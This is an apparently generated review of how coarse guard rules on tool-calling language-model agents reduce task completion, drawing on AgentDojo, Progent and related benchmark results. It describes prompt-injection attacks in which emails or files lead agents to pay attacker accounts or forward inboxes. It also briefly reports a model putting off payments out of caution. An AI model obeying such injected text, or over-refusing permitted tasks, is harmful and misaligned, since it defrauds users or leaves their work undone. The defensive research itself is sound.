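# Measuring the utility cost of coarse safety rules on language-model agent benchmarks

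## How a coarse rule stops legitimate work

A language-model agent is a large language model that can call tools, such as functions that search a mailbox, read an account history, book a flight or send money. A user states a task, and the model chooses which function to call next and with what arguments. Because these calls have effects outside the conversation, many developers place a guard between the agent and its tools. The guard checks each proposed call against a set of rules, then allows it, blocks it or asks a person to decide. Broad rules are the easiest to write, but they also block legitimate calls. For example, a "no transfers" rule stops the monthly rent as well as a fraudulent payment. Researchers measure this loss of legitimate work on benchmarks, which are collections of simulated tasks with automatic scoring.

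### Agents, traces and injected instructions

An agent works in a loop, which *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes before adding a guard to it. The model reads the user's request and produces either a tool call or a signal that it has finished. The environment (the mailbox, bank or calendar behind the tools) runs the call and returns a result. The model reads the result and picks its next step, continuing until it signals that it has finished or reaches a step limit. An error message is returned like any other result, so an agent whose call fails can try something else.

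A trace is the ordered record of a run's messages, tool calls and tool results. Some definitions include only the calls. *AgentLTL* (2026), a framework for checking whether agents follow procedures, defines a trace as a finite sequence of calls, each with a tool name, arguments, a result and a position. Guards of this kind check the trace and ignore the model's reasoning because, as *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) explains, reasoning affects the outside world only through the calls it leads to. They therefore cannot prevent harm in the agent's written reply, such as bad medical advice.

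Guards matter even when the user and developer both mean well, because an attacker can write instructions into data that the agent will read, such as an email, a web page or a shared file. This is called prompt injection. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *AgentDojo* that language models, which take in everything as text, have no formal way to distinguish instructions from data. Their benchmark, also called AgentDojo, pairs ordinary tasks with attackers' goals. In its banking environment, one user asks the agent to pay a bill saved in a file, while one attacker wants it to send the attacker as much money as possible.

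Attackers have also tried this outside the laboratory. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports on an invoice email, described by the security firm Barracuda, that contained hidden text instructing a summarizing assistant to add a fake priority action that changed a vendor's payment details. The attack still needed an employee to read the summary and wire the money, but an agent with a transfer tool could send it without anyone's help.

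Suppose a user asks an agent to pay this month's invoice from a supplier the firm has paid before. The agent calls read_inbox to find the invoice, get_transactions to look up the supplier's account, and send_money to pay. The inbox also contains an attacker's email telling the agent to "pay the March difference" into an account the firm has never dealt with. An agent that obeys makes the same three calls, with a different payee in the last one. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) compares two banking runs of this kind and observes that the final call alone is not enough to distinguish them. The runs differ in what the trace had established before that call.

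### Propositions and the rules built from them

A guard can act only on the distinctions its atomic propositions make. An atomic proposition is a yes-or-no statement about a call or a trace, such as "this call is a transfer" or "this payee appears in the account records". In *MENTOR*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) compute these propositions from the tool, its arguments and, where needed, the outcome of the call. Rules combine propositions using "and", "or" and "not", along with temporal operators that specify when something must hold.

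Linear temporal logic, a widely used language for such rules, has operators for next, eventually, always and until, which describe how a trace continues from a given point. *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks* (2025) applies it to agent traces. A guard deciding on a pending call can check only past events, so *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) uses three operators that describe the past: PREVIOUS (the property held at the preceding relevant event), ONCE (a matching event occurred at some earlier point) and SINCE (a condition has held without a break since some earlier event).

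ONCE is enough for the supplier. In words, the guard allows a transfer only if its payee appeared earlier in the account records. In symbols:

$$\square\,\forall p\,\bigl(\mathrm{transfer}(p)\rightarrow\blacklozenge\,\mathrm{knownPayee}(p)\bigr)$$

The square means "at every point in the trace", $\forall p$ means "for every payee $p$", the arrow means "implies", and the black diamond is ONCE. Kekatos and colleagues write the rule as the violation to look for, $\mathrm{transfer}(p)\land\neg\blacklozenge\,\mathrm{knownPayee}(p)$, which is a transfer to $p$ with no earlier record of $p$. They count an account as known if earlier account data listed it in a recipient or sender field. An account number that appears only in the text of an email does not count, so the supplier is a known payee and the stranger is not.

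Without $p$, the rule would require only that *some* known payee appeared before the transfer. The agent would meet that requirement as soon as it opened the transaction history, and could then send the money to the stranger. Leaving out detail can also make a rule too strict. Anand and colleagues use a travel manual that forbids flights on routes shorter than 500 km. If the propositions leave out the route, a single result under 500 km forbids all flights, including the 700 km flight from Toronto to Chicago.

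Granularity is how finely the propositions distinguish calls and traces. Coarse propositions put many different calls under one description. The guard can then block too much if that description is in the rule's prohibition, or too little if it is in the condition that lifts the prohibition. Arguments are one place to add detail. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) also lists which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, how much data goes back to the model, and how much authority a sub-agent receives.

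### Three rules, four outcomes

Three rules could govern transfers from the firm's account. The coarsest forbids all transfers. A finer one, the formula above, forbids transfers to payees absent from the records. The finest forbids a transfer only when the payee is absent from the records and the user has not named the payee. All three rules stop the payment to the stranger, but only the coarsest also stops the payment to the supplier. Two more cases show the remaining differences. In one, the user asks the agent to pay a new plumber and types in the plumber's account number. In the other, the attacker once sent the firm a single cent, so the records now list the attacker's account as a sender.

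| Proposed transfer | No transfers | No payees outside the records | No payees that neither user nor records named |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the known supplier, at the user's request | Block, wrongly | Allow | Allow |
| To the stranger, at the email's request | Block | Block | Block |
| To the new plumber, at the user's request | Block, wrongly | Block, wrongly | Allow |
| To the attacker who once sent a cent, at the email's request | Block | Allow, wrongly | Allow, wrongly |

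Each call has one of four outcomes: a harmful call is blocked or missed, or a legitimate call is blocked or allowed. A call is harmful if the intended policy forbids it. The intended policy is what the account's owner would want after looking at the particular case, which may differ from the written rule. If the written rule defined harm instead, every block would be correct by definition.

A guard over-blocks when it blocks a call that the user's task needs and the intended policy permits. The prohibitions that Sankar and colleagues enforce include one on cancelling a non-refundable airline ticket. A customer's task may fail without that call, but the guard is correct to block it because the policy forbids the cancellation.

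The blanket ban is the only rule in the table that stopped every attack, so it would be the best choice if stopped attacks were all that counted. An agent blocked from doing anything is perfectly secure by that measure. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues for also measuring false denials and the burden on users, and notes that the field has no agreed criteria for doing so.

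Even the finest of the three rules over-blocks. A supplier may change banks and send the new account number by email. Paying that supplier and paying the stranger are both transfers to an account named only in an email, so any rule built from these propositions must treat them alike. A guard that stops the attack will therefore also block some legitimate payments. AgentDojo's task of paying a bill from a file can pose the same problem if the payee's details appear only in the file. Distinguishing the payments requires a new proposition, such as that a person has confirmed the account by telephone. Requiring human approval for payments and vendor changes, as Barracuda advises in Mascellino's report, would supply one.

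### Blocked calls and failed tasks

An agent can still complete a task after a guard blocks one of its calls. By default, the guard of Shi and colleagues returns a message that explains the refusal and tells the agent to try other tools or arguments. In their worked example, an injected email leads the agent to try to forward the user's inbox to an attacker. The guard blocks the call, and the agent goes on to post the summary the user wanted. If the blocked call is legitimate, like the plumber's payment, the guard can ask the user to approve it. The agent can also find a permitted way to reach the same goal. In one telecom task of Sankar and colleagues, an agent that had learned why the guard refused its call switched from a bill that was not yet overdue to one that was, and completed the task.

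When the guard gave its reasons, agents met the missing requirement and later carried out only 48 of 526 denied actions. The 526 include actions that the policy forbids altogether, so this is not the recovery rate for legitimate calls. Anand and colleagues found that an agent given a bare refusal can keep repeating blocked attempts until the task fails. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond OAuth* that users asked to approve a stream of low-level calls cannot in practice check them, and so switch on automatic approval.

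For these reasons, a count of blocks can overstate the work lost. Kekatos and colleagues replay recorded harmless runs and count how many would have triggered a rule. They call this count a proxy for the utility cost because they did not rerun the tasks with the block in place.

Agents can fail tasks for reasons unrelated to the guard. The models that Debenedetti and colleagues tested in 2024 solved fewer than 66% of AgentDojo's tasks with no attack. The five Qwen models that Sankar and colleagues tested completed 72.7% of customer-service tasks on another benchmark, τ²-bench, without a guard. The model's choices also vary by chance, so two attempts at the same task can diverge before the guard has refused anything. Sankar and colleagues ran their largest model once with bare refusals and once with explained ones. It solved 43 tasks only in the run with bare refusals, but in 35 of those tasks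 it met no refusal in the run with explanations, so those 35 are not evidence against explanations. A fair estimate of how much a guard reduces task completion therefore compares the same agent on the same tasks with and without the guard, over enough runs to average out chance differences.

### Where the coarseness comes from

The agent may fail to pay the supplier because the guard cannot read the payee, because the rule doesn't take the payee into account, or because nobody gave the agent permission to send money. A benchmark records the same failed task in all three cases, even though the remedies have little in common.

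Rewriting a rule does not help if its vocabulary is at fault. Kekatos and colleagues sorted tools into classes by keywords in their names, so a tool with "transfer" or "invoice" in its name generally counted as a financial commitment. Their general rules then required an earlier approval for every risky class of action. But an AgentDojo run contains only one user message, at the start, so the user has no chance to approve a proposed action. The approval condition was therefore never met, and the rules flagged every action of a risky type. A better rule of this kind would need a trace that contains more information.

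Sometimes an author writes a crude rule even though the vocabulary allows a more precise one. For example, a guard that can read the payee can enforce either the formula above or a blanket "no transfers" rule. Milder cases are easy to overlook. Of the 45 rules that Sankar and colleagues wrote for τ²-bench, two were stricter than the benchmark's own policy. The author can fix such rules by rewriting them, at the risk of letting an attack through.

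Permissions determine what an agent may do before any rule about a particular call applies. On today's web they are usually OAuth scopes, which a user grants to let one service act on another. As Sharma and colleagues explain, a bank can ask the user to grant "transfer" but not "transfer $100 to Bob". They do not think finer scopes would solve this, since amounts are continuous, combinations of arguments multiply, and "a quarter of my Citi balance" has no value until someone looks up the balance. A spending cap is not a substitute either, because a $500 limit does not authorize an agent to pay $499 when the user said $100.

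A coarse grant of this sort gives the agent too much authority, but withholding it, the obvious defence, gives the agent too little. Sankar and colleagues withheld write permission on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents. Their policy could grant permission for individual effects, but the sessions they tested had permission only to read, so the guard blocked legitimate writes along with the attackers'. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) describes a general choice between excess authority and friction at run time, and the figures it cites suggest that practice tends towards excess authority. In one vendor's analysis of cloud systems, identities used only 1% of the permissions they held. Agents do not make up for this by using only the privileges they need. Across 544 scenarios, 6 of 11 agents chose a more privileged tool than necessary in over 30% of cases.

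## AgentDojo: task completion with and without defenses

AgentDojo has fixed tasks, automatic scoring, and published runs of the same agent with and without several defenses, so it can be used to compare task completion under each condition. One defense, the tool filter, removes whole tools from the agent before a run starts, which is about as coarse as a restriction on tool calls can be. In the original results for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the agent still completed slightly more tasks with the filter than without it. This result depends partly on how the filter chooses tools and partly on which tasks the benchmark contains.

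### Tasks, attacker goals and scoring

Debenedetti and colleagues built four simulated environments, each with its own tools and invented data, and wrote 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals for them. They paired each user task with every attacker goal from the same environment, which gave 629 security cases.

| Environment | Tools | User tasks | Attacker goals | Security cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
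| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (messages, web pages, files) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel (flights, hotels, restaurants, cars) | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking (payments, statements) | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

Each user task has a utility function, which is code that checks whether the agent solved the task. The function takes the agent's final answer and copies of the environment from before and after the run, and returns true or false. If the user asked how many appointments they have on 15 May, the function can look for the right number in the answer. If the user asked for a payment, it can compare the two copies to check for a new transfer of the right amount to the right payee. A similar function checks whether the attacker's goal was achieved. Debenedetti and colleagues used fixed code instead of a language model for these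 checks because an injection that fools the agent might also fool a model judging the run.

The utility function checks only the result of a run, so an agent can still pass if a guard blocks one of its calls and it finds another way to complete the task. Each task comes with a list of calls that would solve it, but AgentDojo uses this list to place the attacks. The attacker's text goes only into the results of tools that the task requires, so an agent doing the task will probably read it.

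The standard attack is a note written to look like it came from the user. It includes the model's name and a request to carry out the attacker's goal before returning to the original task, so a hijacked agent may well complete both tasks.

Later versions of the benchmark contain more cases. The US AI Safety Institute's *AgentDojo-Inspect*, a modified copy, added attacker goals involving bulk data theft to Workspace, and the main version has since adopted them. *SecOPD* (2026), a study of training models to resist injections, lists 949 cases, 560 of them in Workspace. Workspace now has 14 attacker goals instead of six and makes up 59% of all cases, up from 38%, so averages over all cases are not fully comparable with those from 2024.

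### What the three metrics reveal about over-blocking

Debenedetti and colleagues report three fractions. For the original version they are:

$$\text{benign utility}=\frac{\text{user tasks solved with no attack present}}{97}$$

$$\text{utility under attack}=\frac{\text{cases with the user's task solved and no harmful side effects}}{629}$$

$$\text{targeted attack success rate}=\frac{\text{cases in which the attacker's goal is met}}{629}$$

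Of AgentDojo's three metrics, benign utility is the best for measuring over-blocking. No attacker is present, so any call the guard blocks is one the agent made while trying to serve the user. The utility cost is benign utility without the guard minus benign utility with it. This is a net figure, so if a guard makes the agent fail five tasks it would otherwise complete but helps it complete six others, the utility cost is negative. Only a task-by-task comparison would reveal the five failures. Benign utility also misses wrongful blocks when the agent still completes the task.

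Utility under attack is harder to interpret because a case can fail when the model cannot do the task, when the attack distracts it, or when the guard blocks a call it needs. Some cases fail whatever the agent does. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) shows one in which the attacker's text overwrote the bill the user wanted to pay. A guard that blocks too much can still raise this metric if it prevents more failures from distraction than it causes. Definitions of the metric also differ. *SecOPD* counts every solved user task, so a run that completes both the user's task and the attacker's counts toward both utility and attack success.

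The attack success rate doesn't measure over-blocking. Of the ten models in the 2024 paper, Command-R+ had the lowest rate, 0.95%, but it solved only 25.4% of the tasks when there was no attack. *CT0* (2026), which introduces a model for cybersecurity work, compares guards on 32 AgentDojo tasks and 64 attacked runs. Without a guard, the agent completed 23 tasks and the attacker succeeded 16 times. Two of the guards reduced the attacker's successes to similar levels, four and two, but the agent completed only 13 tasks with the first guard and 22 with the second.

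### The four built-in defenses

Debenedetti and colleagues tested GPT-4o with four defenses, two of which only change the text that the model reads. Delimiting puts symbols around every tool result and tells the model never to obey instructions between them. Prompt repetition restates the user's request after each tool call. Neither defense can block a tool call, so any drop in completed tasks comes from the model's own behavior.

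The injection detector is a small classifier that scans every tool result for signs of an attack and aborts the run if it finds any. A false alarm therefore leaves the user's task unfinished, and the agent can't try another approach.

The tool filter runs once, before the agent reads any outside data. The model receives the user's request, the available tools, and an instruction to list the relevant ones. The software then removes every other tool, and the agent begins its usual loop. If the user wants a summary of their emails, the list may contain only the tool for reading email. An attacker can still use an email to inject an instruction to send a message, but the agent has no tool for sending one. The attacker cannot change the list, because the model wrote it before reading the attacker's text.

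The filter amounts to a rule with a single atomic proposition, "this call's tool is on the list". If $q$ is the user's request and $S(q)$ the list that the model draws up for it, then the agent can make a call $c$ only under this condition:

$$\mathrm{tool}(c)\in S(q)$$

The proposition is coarse because it ignores the tool call's arguments and everything that has happened in the run. But the list of tools changes with the request, so unlike a blanket "no transfers" rule, the filter should keep the transfer tool for a user who asks to pay the rent and remove it for one who asks about last month's spending.

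### The 2024 results for GPT-4o

These are the published results for the standard attack, in percent. The last column is the utility cost in percentage points, where negative values mean utility increased.

| Defense | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate | Utility cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.00 | 50.01 | 47.69 | – |
| Delimiting | 72.66 | 55.64 | 41.65 | −3.7 |
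| Injection detector | 41.49 | 21.14 | 7.95 | 27.5 |
| Prompt repetition | 85.53 | 67.25 | 27.82 | −16.5 |
| Tool filter | 73.13 | 56.28 | 6.84 | −4.1 |

The paper reports some of these numbers inconsistently. Its table of defenses gives an attack success rate of 57.69% with no defense, but its table of models gives 47.69% for the same agent and attack. The lower figure is correct, because Shavit (2026), in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, checked the published runs and found 300 successful attacks in 629. For the tool filter, the rate is 7.5% in the text but 6.84% in the table. The introduction gives a ceiling of 66%, but the full results list GPT-4o at 69.0% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 78.2%.

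The detector and the tool filter stopped attacks about equally well, but the detector caused the agent to fail well over a third of the tasks it could otherwise do. Debenedetti and colleagues attribute this loss to false alarms. The filter raised benign utility by about four points.

A restriction can raise task completion in more than one way. The agent's prompt normally contains documentation for every tool in the environment, which can take up to 4,000 tokens (word fragments). A shorter list gives the model fewer wrong tools to choose from. Drawing up the list may also make the model think about the task before it starts. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that several of their defenses help because they put more emphasis on the user's instructions. That explanation fits prompt repetition, which produced by far the largest gain, better than it fits the filter. The paper does not test any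 of these explanations. For example, it does not compare the filter with a shorter list made up of the tools the task needs and others chosen at random.

The filter's higher benign utility may also be due to chance. The printed percentages match 434/629 without a defense and 460/629 with the filter, not fractions of 97, the number of tasks. They therefore seem to count each task once for every attacker goal in its environment, so a Banking task counts nine times and a Slack task five. The paper's margin of error, about 3.6 points either way, also fits 629 separate results. With only 97 tasks, a margin of about nine points would be more realistic.

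Shavit scored the same runs again on 76 of the tasks, counting each task once. The agent solved 51 tasks (67.1%) without a defense and 53 (69.7%) with the tool filter. There was only one attack-free run per task, so a second attempt could easily erase or reverse this difference. With the detector, the agent solved 32 tasks, a loss much too large for a second attempt to erase. The runs therefore give no sign that the filter lowers GPT-4o's benign utility, but they are weak evidence that it raises it. The totals also don't show how many tasks the filter broke, because a net gain of two could mean two gained and none lost, or eight gained and six lost.

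The gain in task completion under attack, from 50.0% to 56.3%, is simpler to explain. When the filter prevents an agent from carrying out the attacker's task, the agent has fewer ways to be diverted from the user's task, so it completes some tasks it would otherwise have failed. This would happen even if the filter had no effect on benign runs.

### Attacks that need no extra tools

The filter works well on AgentDojo because, as Debenedetti and colleagues explain, many of the user tasks only read data while the attacker wants to write or send something. In such a case the tool names are enough to tell the two apart. The condition can be made exact. Let $U$ be the set of tools that the user's task needs and $A$ the set that the attack needs. The filter leaves the task possible if $U\subseteq S(q)$, and it makes the attack impossible if $A\not\subseteq S(q)$. A list can meet both conditions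 only if the attack needs some tool that the task does not. Otherwise

$$A\subseteq U\subseteq S(q),$$

and every list that is long enough for the user is long enough for the attacker.

Debenedetti and colleagues found that the tools for the user's task also suffice for the attack in 17% of their 629 cases, or about 107. In these cases, a rule based only on tool names cannot block the attack without also blocking the task. For example, one user in Banking wants to send Spotify the difference after a price rise, while an attacker wants to move as much money as possible to another account. Both need the tool that sends money, so a rule that allows one and stops the other has to depend on the payee or the amount. Shi and colleagues criticize the filter for ignoring tool arguments like these.

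The 17% roughly accounts for the attacks that still succeeded. If GPT-4o had always listed exactly the tools it needed, and had fallen for the attack in these cases as often as it does overall (47.7%), attacks would have succeeded in 17% of 47.7%, or about 8% of all cases. The observed rate was 6.8%. This check is rough, since these attacks may be easier or harder than average, but it suggests that GPT-4o's lists included few unnecessary tools.

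In the other 83% of cases, a perfect list would stop the attack without interfering with the user's task, but writing that list in advance can be difficult. In one of AgentDojo's Banking tasks, the user asks the model to read the file "landlord-notices.txt" and follow its instructions. The model must choose its tools before it opens the file, so it has to guess what the landlord wants. The task fails if the model lists too few tools, but the attacker can also use any extra tools it lists to be safe.

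Open requests of this kind are also easier to attack, so a good guess by the filter matters most there. *AutoDojo* (2026), which generates new attacks instead of using a fixed text, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash without a defense. In Banking, the attacks succeeded in 13.9% of cases where the user had fully specified the task and in 66.7% of cases where the user had left the action itself open.

AgentDojo does not test assistants that handle several requests in one conversation. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that such an assistant would give the attacker another opening, because the attacker could inject an instruction to wait until a later request brings the right tools. Limiting the agent's tools also does not restrict what it writes in its reply. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) reports that one attacker goal in the Travel suite of AgentDojo version 1.2.2 requires only a sentence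 in the final answer.

### Newer models without a defense

GPT-4o's 69% is now a low baseline. *Kairos* (2026), which presents its own guard, reports benign utility of 82.7% for GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, and 87.0% for the newer Qwen3.6-35B. *AutoDojo* reports 89.5% for DeepSeek-v4-Pro. Smaller and older models still do much worse. Xu and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models, most small enough to run on a single device, and found an average of 59.4%. The table gives the results in percent, all without an added defense.

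| Model | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate | Source and basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 89.5 | – | under 10 | *AutoDojo*, fixed attack |
| Alias3-max | 87.5 | 87.5 | 0 | *CT0*, 32 tasks, 64 attacked runs |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 87.0 | 72.0 | 28.3 | *Kairos*, mean of the four environments |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7 | 59.8 | 47.0 | *Kairos*, mean of the four environments |
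| GPT-5.2 | 60 | 50 | 0 | Shavit, 10 tasks, 20 attacked runs |
| 15 open-weight models | 59.4 | 50.2 | 16.7 | Xu and colleagues, mean of the models |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 29.8 | 24.6 | 32.3 | *Kairos*, mean of the four environments |

The rows differ in tasks, version and averaging, so small gaps between them mean little. GPT-5.2's 60% is six tasks out of ten. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 33% on AgentDojo but no figure for completed tasks, so readers cannot tell how useful the agent was.

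A high benign score makes over-blocking easier to measure. If a guard wrongly blocks a call in a task that the model would have failed anyway, benign utility does not change. Llama-3.3-70B fails about 70% of the tasks without a guard, so even a guard that blocked everything could lower its score by at most 29.8 points. With DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a wrong block can lower the score in nearly every task. *AutoDojo* found that a detector called PIGuard lowered that model's benign utility by 35.1 points, from 89.5% to 54.4%. A high score also leaves little room for gains, so prompt repetition could not add 16.5 points to a score of 89.5%.

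The benefit of a defense is harder to show on the strongest models. Shavit had planned to run a new guard live with GPT-5.2, but none of the 20 attacks on the undefended agent succeeded, so there was nothing for a defense to reduce and Shavit did not run the defended versions. On a model like this, a guard tested against the standard attack can only lower task completion or leave it unchanged, so using no guard would seem best.

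That conclusion would be premature, because the standard attack is a fixed text from 2024. Against DeepSeek-v4-Pro with PIGuard, the fixed attack never succeeded, but attacks generated by *AutoDojo* succeeded in 8.2% of all cases and 13.2% of Banking cases. *Bounded Agents* (2026) treats the model as fully compromised in its security experiment and takes the attacker's calls from the benchmark's own solutions. This tests how well the rules stop bad calls, regardless of how often a particular model makes them. The paper measures utility separately in live runs of Claude Sonnet 4.6, where strict enforcement of its rules lowered task completion by 13.9 points.

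A model's own caution can also lower the baseline. AgentDojo's default prompt instructs the agent not to make assumptions about the values it enters into a tool. *Render Before Reading* (2026) recorded no successful attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 with that prompt, but in the runs inspected, the model often put off payments with incomplete details. The study then switched to a prompt stating that the agent had enough information to act. A task the model declines in this way counts as failed with or without a guard, so the guard's utility cost does not include it.

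A defense that lowers task completion only slightly on AgentDojo can lower it much more elsewhere. *AgentDyn* (2026) compared AgentDojo with its own benchmark, whose tasks require the agent to adapt to what it finds along the way. Under attack, undefended GPT-4o completed about half the tasks on both. With defenses added, it mostly stayed above 50% on AgentDojo, but every defense based on GPT-4o caused a sharp drop on AgentDyn. Many of these defenses let very few attacks through on AgentDyn because they blocked so much else. A list of tools drawn up in advance interferes least when the request shows which tools the task will need, as AgentDojo's requests often do.

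## Progent: rules about whole tools and rules about arguments

Shi and colleagues built Progent, a guard that can check any argument of a tool call, such as the payee or the amount. AgentDojo's tool filter ignores arguments. In their tests, Progent stopped more attacks than the filter and reduced task completion less, and they attribute both results to its checks on arguments. Their data support this explanation for the attacks, but much less for the completed tasks.

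### Rules, default blocking and updates

A Progent rule names one tool, allows or forbids calls to it, and lists conditions on the arguments. A condition can compare numbers, look for a value in a list or match a text pattern. For the supplier's invoice, a rule might allow send_money when the recipient is the supplier's account and the amount is at most $500. The guard checks the forbidding rules for a tool before the allowing ones, and it blocks any call that matches no rule. If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that policy $P$ allows, then a call to tool $t$ with arguments $v$ is in that set under this condition:

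$$t(v)\in A(P)\iff \text{no forbid rule for } t \text{ matches } v\ \text{ and some allow rule for } t \text{ matches } v$$

With default blocking, a forgotten rule leads to over-blocking and not to a missed attack.

These conditions describe a single call. The language has no operator like ONCE, so a rule can't require that the payee appeared earlier in the account records. Progent handles history by rewriting its rules during the run. After the agent reads the records, an update can put the supplier's account number into the rule for send_money.

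A language model writes the initial policy from the user's request and the tool descriptions, before the agent reads any outside data. After a tool call, the model decides whether the policy might need an update, without seeing the call's result. If so, it reads the result and proposes a new policy. The result may contain an attacker's text, so the proposed policy may serve the attacker.

Progent therefore uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values satisfy a logical formula, to check whether the proposed policy $P'$ allows any call that the old policy $P$ does not. If there is no such call, then $A(P')\subseteq A(P)$, and the update is a narrowing that takes effect at once. Otherwise it is an expansion and needs approval. An update that changes nothing counts as a narrowing, and one that adds a permission is an expansion even if it removes five others.

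In the paper's example, the user asks the agent to carry out the actions in an email from alice@gmail.com with the subject "TODOs for the week". The first policy allows only search_emails, and only with that sender and subject.

| Step | Agent's call | Result | Policy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | search_emails | A to-do list: summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack | Expansion: adds read_emails, get_slack_info and send_slack_msg |
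| 2 | get_slack_info | The user's handle is alice | Narrowing: Slack messages may go only to alice |
| 3 | read_emails | Twenty emails, one with an injected instruction to forward the inbox to eve@evil.com | Unchanged, or a proposed expansion that the approver refuses |
| 4 | send_email to Eve | The guard blocks the call and explains why | Unchanged |
| 5 | send_slack_msg to alice | The guard allows the call, and the task is complete | – |

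The solver cannot determine whether an expansion is justified. In steps 1 and 3, text in an email leads to a request for more permissions, but only the request in step 1 serves the user. Refusing every expansion prevents the agent from posting the summary, while accepting every one lets the agent send the inbox to Eve if the injection also works on the model that writes the updates.

### Results on AgentDojo and ASB

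Shi and colleagues ran AgentDojo with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer. They approved every expansion automatically, to represent a careless user, and always allowed non-sensitive tools that only read data. Attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. The current version of the paper shows utility only in bar charts, but an earlier version has tables with these results, in percent:

| Defense | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate | Utility cost (points) |
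|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4 | 53.4 | 41.2 | – |
| Prompt repetition | 83.5 | 67.4 | 25.9 | −4.1 |
| Delimiting | 73.2 | 60.4 | 23.9 | 6.2 |
| Tool filter | 66.0 | 61.7 | 8.4 | 13.4 |
| Injection detector | 37.1 | 18.1 | 7.6 | 42.3 |
| Progent | 76.3 | 61.2 | 2.2 | 3.1 |

The two versions give different attack success rates for Progent, probably because the set of attacks changed. The current version leaves out two attacker goals in Travel that only steer the agent towards another legitimate hotel, which removes 40 of the 629 cases. In the earlier tables, 14 attacks succeeded against Progent, eight of them in Travel. Excluding those eight leaves six successes in 589 cases, or 1.0%, so the lower rate is not evidence that the guard improved between versions.

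The second benchmark, ASB (Agent Security Bench), has ten agent scenarios and five attack templates. Progent reduced attack success from 70.3% to 3.9% with no hand-written rules. The earlier version reported attack success of 7.4%, and benign utility of 71.0% compared with 72.5% without a defense. Three defenses that only change the prompt left attack success between 66% and 74%. The 1.5-point drop in benign utility is small compared with the differences between test set-ups. *DRIFT* (2025), which presents a rival guard, lists benign utility of 78.0% for Progent on the same benchmark.

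ASB provides little evidence about argument conditions. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools, so the main difficulty was choosing the right tools. Hand-written rules reduced attack success to zero.

### Why the filter completed fewer tasks

According to Shi and colleagues, the filter loses utility because it ignores arguments and must either block a whole tool or allow it completely. But for a given list of tools, argument conditions can only block more calls. If the filter and Progent start from the same list $S$, then

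$$\{\,t(v): t\in S \text{ and } v \text{ meets the conditions}\,\}\subseteq\{\,t(v): t\in S\,\}.$$

Argument conditions could still help indirectly if the policy writer listed more tools because it could restrict each one. However, the filter's prompt covers only which tools are relevant and does not mention risk, so there is no obvious reason the model would leave out a useful tool for safety.

Given the earlier tables, policy updates seem to be a better explanation. The agent completed 77 of the 97 tasks without a defense, 64 with the filter and 74 with Progent. It completed 68 with Progent when updates were switched off, so updates account for six of the ten additional tasks it completed with Progent compared with the filter.

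| Environment | No defense | Tool filter | Progent without updates | Progent with updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking (16 tasks) | 14 | 13 | 12 | 14 |
| Slack (21) | 20 | 15 | 13 | 19 |
| Travel (20) | 15 | 14 | 15 | 14 |
| Workspace (40) | 28 | 22 | 28 | 27 |
| Total (97) | 77 | 64 | 68 | 74 |

Updates helped only in Slack and Banking. *DRIFT* identifies six open-ended AgentDojo tasks, in which the agent must find out what to do from its data. Five of them are in these two environments. CaMeL, a defense that derives fixed constraints from the user's request, completed none of the six.

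Without updates, Progent did slightly worse than the filter in Slack and Banking even though it could read arguments. Its remaining advantage came almost entirely from Workspace, where it completed six more tasks. This may be because Progent always lets the agent search mail, calendars and files, so the agent loses less when the policy writer forgets one of those tools.

Another difference is that an agent with Progent gets an explanation after each block, whereas an agent with the filter never learns that a tool is missing. The paper does not test the separate effects of this feedback and the always-allowed tools.

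The size of the filter's loss is uncertain. In AgentDojo's original results, the filter raised benign utility from 69.0% to 73.1%, but in Shi and colleagues' runs it lowered it from 79.4% to 66.0%. The original averages seem to give more weight to tasks in environments with more attacker goals, but applying the same weights to the newer results still gives a loss of about 12 points. The difference may come from the model, since the original runs used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o and Shi and colleagues used the August version. Under attack, the filter completed about as many tasks as Progent (61.7% and 61.2%), so its disadvantage appears only in the attack-free runs.

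Shavit separates the effect of arguments more cleanly by checking recorded runs against the same plans with and without argument conditions. The list of tools provided most of the protection. Conditions on arguments and on the order of calls stopped a few more percentage points of attacks, but also stopped some harmless tasks.

The evidence that rules about arguments improve security is stronger. In Banking, where the user's task and the attack often need the same payment tool, attacks succeeded in 15.3% of cases with the filter, 9.7% with Progent but no updates, and 2.8% with Progent and updates. An update can restrict send_money to the payee on a bill that the agent has just read.

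### Four ways to handle expansions

Shi and colleagues compared four approver settings. The attack rates below are from the current version of the paper, and the utility figures are from the earlier tables. The paper plots utility for the other two settings but doesn't print the values.

| Setting | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 70.1% | 57.2% | 2.5% |
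| Apply narrowings, deny expansions | plotted only | plotted only | under 1.0% |
| Approve all updates | 76.3% | 61.2% | 1.0% |
| Human review | plotted only | plotted only | 0% |

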